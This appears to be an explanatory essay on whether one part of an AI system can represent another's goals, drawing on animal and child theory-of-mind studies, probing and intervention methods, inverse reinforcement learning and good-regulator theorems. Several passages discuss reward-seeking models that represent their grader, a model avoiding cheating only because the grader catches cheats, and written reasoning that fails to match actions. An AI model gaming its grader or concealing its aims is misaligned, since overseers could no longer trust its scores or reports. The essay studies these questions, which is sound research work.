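# Can one part of an AI system represent the goals of another? Theory of mind and internal models in AI

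## Theory of mind, and the parts of an AI system that might have it

Theory of mind is the capacity to predict and explain what someone does by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in apes and then in children. AI researchers now ask whether one part of an AI system can similarly hold an internal model of another part's goals and use that model to choose its own outputs.

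Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to write computer code. The model produces a solution, and an automatic process called the grader scores it, perhaps by running tests. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After enough rounds, the model scores well. It might have learned habits that tend to pass tests, without representing the grader internally. Or it might represent information about the grader, such as what the tests check and what they overlook, and use it to shape each answer.

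*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. High scores do not establish this, because a model that does what its developers intended will produce the same outputs as a reward-seeker as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Their behaviour differs when the grader has a flaw or when there is no grader. In an earlier case of similar ambiguity, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and the agent learned to run to the right. The two behaviours looked the same until the researchers moved the coin.

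### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

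Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get bananas that were out of reach in one of four ways. A trainer held the tape on its last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room while she chose. She was correct on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it. She also did well on problems unrelated to food, choosing a key for an actor locked in a cage and a burning paper wick for an actor shivering beside a heater that had gone out.

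Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was simply matching objects, because every banana, box and stick appeared in every scene of the first set. Association was harder to rule out, since Sarah had climbed on things and reached for things all her life and may have just picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. They also considered an explanation they called empathy, in which she chose what she would do in the actor's place. She would then be attributing a purpose to the actor without inferring anything about what he knows, so they described this as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. This restricted version is the most relevant to graders and game partners, where the first question is whether a system has registered the other's goal.

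Another test gave evidence against the empathy account. Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems with two actors, Keith, who was Sarah's favourite trainer, and "Bill", whom she did not seem to like. For Keith she chose the photograph of a successful solution all eight times. For Bill she did so twice out of eight, and otherwise mostly chose pictures of mishaps, such as Bill falling over the box. So she was not just choosing what she would do herself. But the result also makes it less clear that she was predicting anything, since she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen. Twenty years later Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that work on apes had made no substantial progress on the original question.

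*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a more basic worry raised by some of the philosophers who commented on the 1978 paper, including Daniel Dennett. One animal can often predict another's actions by looking at the world and ignoring the other's mind. If the chocolate is in the basket and someone is looking for food, an observer can reasonably guess, without considering their beliefs, that they will try the basket. A better test needs a case in which belief and reality differ, so that predictions based on the other's beliefs differ from predictions based on the world alone.

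Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), and the standard version is now theirs, the Sally–Anne test.

1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. While Sally is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box.
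4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

A child who points to the basket passes. The child knows the marble is in the box, so the answer can't come from the child's own view of the facts. The last two questions are controls that help distinguish a child who misjudged Sally from one who forgot the start of the story or missed the switch.

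Every child in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschool children without a diagnosis passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed. A second trial added a third hiding place, the experimenter's pocket. The children who failed now pointed to the pocket, where the marble really was, and none pointed to the box. This rules out a fixed preference for one place, or contrariness, and suggests that they were answering with the marble's real location.

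Bloom and German argue that a child can fail the test for reasons unrelated to understanding other minds, because it also demands memory, attention and a grasp of exactly what the question means. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which a photograph, rather than a person's belief, is out of date. Much of theory of mind also develops before children can pass the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Western children typically understand that people can want different things before they understand that people can believe something false, so a child who fails the test may still be able to track goals.

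Passing the test may also prove too little. According to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021), a report on research at Arizona State University, children can get the two-box version right without understanding how other people think, and do not reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven. A child who reasons only that Sally missed the switch, and so will get it wrong, can pass because there is just one wrong box to choose. Still, Baron-Cohen and colleagues' second trial had three places, and most of their preschoolers (mean age about four and a half) passed that too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, some language models were passing the test by 2023, and the same doubt has been raised about what their passes show.

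### The machinery, and who might be modelling whom

Nearly all the AI systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, normally stay fixed once training ends.

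A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns an agent's observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The usual goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the standard setup, the policy does not observe the reward. The reward affects the policy through changes to its weights, so a policy can become very good at earning reward without containing anything that represents reward.

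A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning on tasks, where a grader scores its output. The grader may be a set of tests, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to estimate which answers people prefer. Graders also score models in evaluations, where the scores aren't used for training.

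A component, in what follows, is any part of a larger system that one can mark off from the rest and that has nameable inputs and outputs. Researchers have looked for one component's model of another in five main pairings:

- An agent and its partner, or its opponent, in a game. The agent might represent which object the partner is heading for, or how skilled the partner is.
- A language model and a character in a story it reads or writes. The character exists only in the text, yet to continue the story well the model may need to keep track of what the character wants and wrongly believes.
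- A chatbot and its user. The user is a person, of course, and belongs to the system only in the sense that the user's messages are the chatbot's input.
- An actor and a critic, two networks that many reinforcement learning methods train side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the actor.
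- A trained model and its grader, as in the coding example.

The word "goal" has slightly different meanings across this list. A user has desires in the ordinary sense, while a set of tests only scores some outputs higher than others. A model could represent that scoring pattern much as it might represent a person's wishes. How much a system must contain to count as representing a goal is a separate question. For now, it is enough that the modelling component carries the information and uses it.

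### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Research on apes still faces the difficulty that Dennett saw. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three bonobos, one at a time. Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under a cup while the bonobo watched. In some trials the partner could see this through a window in a barrier, and in others the barrier was solid. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that apes can represent another's ignorance in some form.

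Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, reply that the pointing fits a simpler explanation. A bonobo has reason to point if it represents its partner as ignorant, but also if it represents nothing about his mind and has no idea what he will do next. Townrow and Krupenye note that the bonobos seldom pointed during the warm-up trials, so pointing was not just their default. But the partner had watched the hiding in those trials too, so both explanations predict a low rate there. Royka and Santos would rather see evidence of a positive expectation, such as a bonobo's surprise when an ignorant partner guesses correctly among fifty hiding places.

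Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raise a broader rival explanation in *Chimpanzee minds*. A chimpanzee could sort what it sees into abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", learn what usually follows each, and act accordingly without attributing a mental state to anyone. The AI counterpart is a model that has learned which kinds of answer tend to get high scores.

Even when an animal plainly has beliefs and desires, its behaviour shows what it wants only if one knows what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if one knows what it wants. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point in a 1991 essay, *How to read minds in behavior*. Suppose a model declines to cheat on a coding task. It may be following its developers' wishes, or it may be pursuing a high score in the belief that the grader catches cheats. Both explanations fit the action, and observing more actions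 of the same kind does not help much. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) makes a related criticism of current tests, which check whether a model's answers match people's and pay little attention to the computation that produced them. Testing more behaviours would not solve this problem, since no list of behaviours will cover everything that theory of mind makes possible.

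The reasoning that many language models write before they answer is also unsafe to rely on. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them, and that its written reasoning often fails to match its actions.

With neural networks, though, researchers can record the activations, change them, and run the same trial again, which nobody could do with Sarah.

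A linear probe can test whether an agent's activations carry information about another agent's goal. Suppose an agent plays a game in which its partner is heading for either an apple or a pear. The researcher records the agent's activations over many games, as a list of numbers h, and fits a simple classifier that computes w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive result means "apple" and a negative one means "pear". If the probe is right on games it was not fitted to, the activations carry information about the partner's goal. The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one might work out the goal itself from raw details of the scene. Even if the probe is accurate, the information it finds may not affect anything the agent does.

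Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by intervening, which means deliberately changing the network's activations or beliefs to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the fruit game, one could shift the activations along the direction w until the probe outputs "pear", while the partner keeps walking towards the apple. If the agent then moves as it would for a partner heading to the pear, it was using the information. A sensible control is to make an equally large shift in a random direction, since almost any large disturbance will change what a network does.

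Researchers can also change beliefs through further training, which avoids part of Bennett's problem. Højmark and colleagues take two copies of the same model and train each on invented documents, so that one copy learns that the grader prefers one behaviour and the other learns the opposite. The copies start with the same aims, whatever those are. If each copy then shifts towards the behaviour its documents describe as rewarded, beliefs about the grader were influencing the model's behaviour.

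## What it takes to represent another component's goals

A probe can find information in an agent's internal state that an intervention then shows the agent does not use. It is therefore useful to distinguish four conditions that an internal state might meet, each stricter than the last. In the fruit game, for example, the agent's partner is heading for an apple or a pear, and the internal state could be the activations of one layer in the agent.

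1. Correlation: the state tends to differ according to which fruit the partner is after.
2. Decoding: a linear probe can read the partner's goal from the state in new games.
3. Use: changing the state changes the agent's behaviour in the way one would expect if the state stood for the partner's goal.
4. Combination: the state combines with what the partner believes to give correct predictions of the partner's actions in new situations.

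### What each condition rules out

A correlation between an agent's internal states and its partner's goal shows only that those states vary with the goal, which is not enough for representation. The image from the agent's camera also correlates with the goal, because a partner who wants the pear walks differently from one who wants the apple, but the image does not represent what the partner wants.

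Decoding requires the information to be reliable and easy to extract. This rules out chance patterns in the recorded games and raw pixels that a simple probe could not turn into a goal, but it doesn't rule out other information that correlates with the goal. If the apple is always on the left, a probe that seems to have found the partner's goal may have found the direction of the partner's last step. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as human-like, makes the related point that different networks can arrange their internal states in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

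Requiring that a system use a representation excludes information that is present but doesn't affect what the system does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts the classic demonstration of such use, in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. Some philosophers require the same of beliefs. On Jerry Fodor's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains it, a representation in the head is a belief only if it is ready for use in drawing inferences and in working out how to get what one wants.

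From here on, "goal representation" means a state that meets the first three conditions. It carries information about what another component is trying to achieve, and the component holding it uses that information to choose outputs.

Combination is a stricter requirement, and it is where theory of mind proper comes in. Suppose the agent has a state that means only "my partner will go left". While the apple stays on the left, this state correlates with wanting the apple, a probe can decode it, and changing it changes the agent's behaviour as expected. If somebody moves the apple, the state gives the wrong prediction. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a biological example of a state that guides behaviour but does little else. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere steers them into deeper water, away from oxygen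 that is toxic to them. Dretske was willing to call the magnet a representation, but not a belief, because the bacterium has no integrated set of such systems and does not learn by association. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded how rich the set would have to be as a question of terminology. Combination also comes in degrees, since a state might combine correctly with some of the partner's beliefs and not others.

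Success in a single kind of new situation is weak evidence that a component represents another's goals. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, distinguish associative theory of mind, which maps cues about mental states to likely behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. They note that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the Sally–Anne test. That rule would fail if somebody told Sally that the object had been moved before she came back to look for it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, similarly test for a model of minds that is coherent, abstract and consistent.

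### Inferring a goal from actions

A partner's goal is not visible, so the agent has to get it from what the partner does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by running a model of planning backwards. The observer assumes that the other acts more or less rationally, works out how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, and weights the result by how plausible each goal was to begin with:

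P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all the candidate goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An agent acts "more or less rationally" if it follows the softmax rule, which means it picks each action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the expected value of the action given the goal. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is large it takes the best action almost every time.

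Suppose object A is on the left and object B on the right, and an agent wants one of them. It steps towards its goal with probability 0.8. (Softmax gives this figure when β times the difference in value between the two steps is about 1.39.) The observer starts with no opinion about which object the agent wants, then sees it take two steps left. If it wants A, the probability of those steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it wants B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So

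P(A) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, or about 0.94.

Now someone swaps the objects, so that A is on the right. If the agent saw the swap, it will step right with probability 0.8 if it wants A and 0.2 if it wants B. Averaging over the two goals gives

P(right) = 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.76.

If the agent did not see the swap, it will act on the old layout, and the same sum gives the probability that it steps left.

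An observer could also use a habit model, which ignores goals and counts the agent's past moves. Suppose the observer starts by treating every probability of going left, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After seeing the agent step left twice in two steps, it predicts another left step with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, whatever has happened to the objects. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe a similar method from early game theory called fictitious play, in which each player takes the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. They define a model of an agent broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about the agent. The habit model meets that definition even though it doesn't contain a goal.

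A third observer might infer the goal but assume that the agent always knows where things are. The observers would then predict the next step as follows.

| Observer's model | Agent saw the swap | Agent did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | left, 0.75 | left, 0.75 |
| Goal only | right, 0.76 | right, 0.76 |
| Goal and belief | right, 0.76 | left, 0.76 |

Before the swap, all three models predict a step to the left with a probability of about three quarters, so ordinary play barely distinguishes them. The trial with an unseen swap distinguishes the last two models from each other, but not the habit model from the full one. Distinguishing all three requires trials with both seen and unseen swaps, and more than one run of each, because a step to the right after a seen swap favours a goal model over the habit model by only about three to one.

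Baker and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their experiments on people. They told 16 participants that they were watching aliens move through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused each animation to ask which goal was most likely. Their best model, which allowed an alien to change its goal on the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96. The two differed in a few trials where the wall across the maze had a gap in it. An alien heading for goal B would have taken the short cut through the gap, so one that went around the wall was probably not heading for B. When the alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour, while the crude rule rated the two about equal.

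So high average accuracy shows little about how a system makes its predictions unless the trials include cases where the rival explanations lead to different predictions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, also used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when the constraints on it changed, which is close to the swap. But all the models tested in the 2009 experiments assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so they belong in the "goal only" row of the table.

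### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

The observer in the calculation above knew that there were just two possible goals and exactly how competent the agent was. Without this information the problem gets much harder, as researchers found when they tried to build systems that work out what someone wants by watching them. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function, and the inverse task starts with the policy and infers the reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each outcome.

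In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the basic problem that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This heuristic is sensible, but it is an added assumption that can't be derived from the behaviour itself.

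*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later established how much ambiguity remains for a noisily rational (softmax) agent. It proves that two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes. The first redistributes reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. The second, potential shaping, gives each situation s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Along any path these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting situation, so they never change which action is best. An agent rewarded only for reaching the apple can therefore behave exactly like one that is also rewarded for getting nearer to it and penalized for moving away.

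Much of this ambiguity is harmless or goes away if one can watch the agent in enough different environments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a kind that persists when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. They treat a policy as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

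Their argument uses three deliberately silly explanations that fit any behaviour. In the first, the agent wants nothing, and its planner just happens to output the observed policy. In the second, the agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and picks them greedily. In the third, it wants to avoid exactly those actions, but always picks the worst action for its own goals.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these contrived ones. Any explanation that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself, and the contrived ones add only a line or two. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases will usually be more complex than that. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in the realistic account also produces one that is about equally complex and fits equally well. The result depends on measuring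 complexity in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could contrive a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they want, and cannot learn all of these by watching.

Suppose the observer in the two-object example thinks the agent is equally likely to be one that steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 or one that steps away from its goal with probability 0.8. Two steps left, or even two hundred, now leave the probability of A at exactly one half. Swapping the objects doesn't help the observer identify the goal either, because an agent that wants A and moves towards it and an agent that wants B but moves away from it will both turn round.

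We have a fair idea of what friends and dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at most animals' goals, so an observer can work back from their actions to their beliefs. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Researchers have more to go on when they want to know the goal of a grader, because they can often read its tests. If the component was itself trained, they can read the reward it trained on, but its goal can differ from that reward, as it did for the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

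### Where one component ends and another begins

All this treats the modeller and the modelled as two separate things. Inside one network they may not be. When an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself, the same weights run both players, and a state that seems to encode the partner's goal may encode the agent's own. An actor and a critic often share their early layers. And when a language model writes a story, the activations that encode what a character wants also help to produce what the character does next, so it is unclear whether one thing is modelling another or whether the network has, for the moment, taken the goal on. (Modelling an objective and adopting it are different things, and the mathematical arguments below depend on the difference.)

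There is a good case that the boundaries between components are a matter of choice. A neural network is one long computation, and one can divide it after any layer and call the two parts components. The later part will then carry and use information about whatever the earlier part computes, so the claim that it represents the earlier part becomes trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives this view some support, since a policy can be divided into goals and planning in more than one way. The useful division also depends on the purpose. An engineer repairing a critic needs to separate it from the actor, while someone studying how the whole agent treats its opponent can ignore that division.

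The opposing case is that some divisions between parts reflect how the system is built, regardless of what anyone is studying. If two parts affect each other only through a narrow channel, a researcher can replace one and work out the effect on the other from what passes through the channel. For example, a researcher can swap one set of tests for another without changing the model that writes the code.

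In practice, a researcher should be able to state the other component's goal without mentioning the modeller, and to change that goal without changing the modeller's weights. An arbitrary half of a network fails because it has no goal that can be stated separately. Graders and game partners pass easily. A character passes less cleanly, because a researcher can rewrite the story so that she wants the pear but cannot separate her from the network writing her. An actor and critic with shared layers are the hardest case, because changing those layers changes both.

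### A useful stance or an inner state

Even with the boundaries settled, there may be no further fact about whether a component has goals or represents them. Talk of goals may just be a convenient way to make predictions. Daniel Dennett's version of this idea is the best known, and it is less dismissive than it sounds.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

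Dennett argues that the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and goals to a system, gives predictions about people and chess computers that we could get in no other practical way. An obvious objection is that the stance also works on a lectern. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this tells us nothing we did not already know.

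Attributing beliefs to someone picks out an objective pattern in their behaviour, even if a cleverer observer could predict that behaviour without the intentional stance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human affairs particle by particle, including every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. If they see only particles, they miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Only someone using the stance will notice that pattern. The argument carries over well to AI systems. A set of tests, a reward model and a human judge may all favour short, working code, and a description of the goal captures what they have in common when a description of their machinery would not.

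Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds that the intentional stance is worth adopting only when it unifies varied behavior. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and physiology alone is unlikely to show what these have in common. Saying that the animal wants food does. A thermostat closes one switch in response to one reading, so it has no varied behavior to unify by attributing wishes to it.

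In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues instead that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of an hour's conversation and looks each one up. He accepts that Martians could think as well as we do using quite different mechanisms.

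A similar machine could play the two-object game using a table that lists the right prediction for every history of steps and swaps. Its behaviour would match the last line of the earlier table, but no part of the machine would represent the agent's goal. Altering one row would change only one prediction. In a system that does represent the goal, changing "A" to "B" should change many related predictions at once, in a way that makes sense. Interventions can detect this difference, which observation of the intact system would miss.

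In reply to Block's example, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the talking machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different case, a hypothetical alien of unknown construction named Rudolfo who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even without knowing what is in his head.

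The two sides disagree less about real systems than about imaginary ones. A lookup table covering every history of twenty left-or-right steps needs more than a million rows, and each further step doubles that number. Dennett himself uses this kind of growth to argue that a brain that copes with endless new situations must contain some compact, flexible scheme of representation. He also holds that an inner feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour, which is very nearly the condition of use. But he insists that claims about a pattern in behaviour and claims about a matching pattern inside the head are separate empirical claims, and that only the first is beyond doubt. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) likewise treat whether a system has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act as separate questions.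 Drawing on studies of language models' internals, they argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation.

When one component represents another's goals, the two must meet different standards. For the component being modelled, it is enough to take the intentional stance, that is, to treat it as having goals. For example, we can say which programs a set of tests favours without finding a desire inside it. The component doing the modelling must hold information about those goals and use it. Good predictions alone don't establish this, because it is a claim about what happens inside the component.

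## Mathematical arguments about when one component must model another

Several theorems are meant to show that any system that does a certain job well enough must contain a model of whatever it deals with. They seem to offer a way to learn what a component contains without inspecting it. If such a theorem covered goals, an agent's success with its partner would be enough to establish that the agent represents the partner's goals.

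### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some other system, as an airport's control tower responds to the movements of aircraft. The event s and the response r together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful, on their definition, when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy

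H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome occurs every time.

Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to each event in one fixed way. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator was not the most successful. All of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its behaviour is then a function from the system's events to its own responses, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model of the system. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered those unnecessarily complex.

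"Model" means very little here. Suppose an agent in the fruit game can see which way its partner has turned and succeeds whenever it goes to the same side. The rule "go where the partner goes" produces the same outcome every time. It is a function from the partner's moves to the agent's, so it counts as a model of the partner, although it contains nothing about what the partner wants or will do next. (Entropy doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so a rule that always sent the agent to the wrong side would do equally well.) *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection, noting that the regulator could just return its input. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition of "internal model" is so broad that it covers systems that do not use one.

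### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to conflict with the title claim of Conant and Ashby's paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers these agents by changing the definition of having a model.

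Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its next action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer chooses a "good set", made up of the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of combinations, R, that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then read beliefs off R. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

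ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently after each action and sensor reading, as those of a careful but sometimes forgetful reasoner would. The agent also always "believes" that its goal is being met.

So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but this interpretation isn't required, and the beliefs may not be interesting. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so under the theorem an observer can credit it with a single, unchanging belief that the world is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and leave a fuller account of triviality to later work. They draw on Dennett's intentional stance and hold that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and how to interpret it.

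Such beliefs can be just as uninformative when they are about a partner. Two robots that share a corridor may never collide because each always keeps to its own lane. An observer may say that the first robot believes the second is outside the first robot's lane. The first robot would have the same belief whatever the second was trying to achieve.

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) defines a regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program lets one describe the world with a shorter program. This measure does not depend on an observer's interpretation. The proof compares the world's output with the regulator on and off. The more the regulator simplifies that output, the less plausible it is that the regulator and the world share little information. But the shared information could be about anything in the world's program, so the result does not show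 that the regulator models goals in particular.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a model more strictly, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a known limit on the error. The paper assumes that these probabilities stay the same over time and that the environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state.

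The agent in the theorem takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to some maximum depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

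Given these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, and the error in each is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.2 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of depth 10, and within about 0.02 if it can handle depth 1,000.

In the proof, these estimates come from bets offered to the agent. Suppose pressing a faulty switch turns on a light with probability 0.8, and a researcher wants to recover that number from the agent.

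1. The researcher asks the agent to press the switch ten times, and lets it choose between two goals: that the light comes on at most r times, or that it comes on more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move reveals the choice.
2. The researcher repeats the question for each r from 0 to 10.
3. The researcher notes the value of r at which the agent changes from "more than r" to "at most r", and divides it by ten.

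When r is 7, "more than seven" succeeds with probability 0.68, so an optimal agent picks it. When r is 8, the agent picks "at most eight" instead, which succeeds with probability 0.62. Switching at 8 gives the correct estimate of 0.8. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any action is to work.

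This method recovers information from the agent's choices, so the information must affect those choices. But the theorem does not identify an internal state that holds the information or show that the agent plans with it.

### When the environment contains another agent

A partner can be treated as part of the environment if its behaviour depends only on things the agent can see. Write π(b | s) for the probability that the partner takes action b in state s, and T for the physical effects of both agents' actions. The probability of reaching state s′ is then

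P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions. If the other assumptions hold, the world-model theorem applies, and a sufficiently capable agent must encode how its partner behaves, at least as far as that behaviour affects what happens next.

A world model need not encode the partner's goal. In the two-object game, if object A is always on the left, "the partner steps left with probability 0.8" is a complete world model, whether the partner wants A or just likes going left.

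If the objects instead move about in full view, an accurate model must predict that the partner will step left when A is on the left and right when A is on the right. The model therefore contains enough information to work out that the partner is heading for A. The agent could still store these predictions as a lookup table with a row for every layout. Such tables grow so quickly that an agent with limited memory would probably represent the goal instead, but the theorem does not assume limited memory.

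In more realistic cases, several of the assumptions fail. The partner's goal is hidden, so the agent cannot observe the full state. If the partner's goal never changes, no sequence of actions leads from a state where it wants the apple to one where it wants the pear. If the partner learns, the probabilities change over time.

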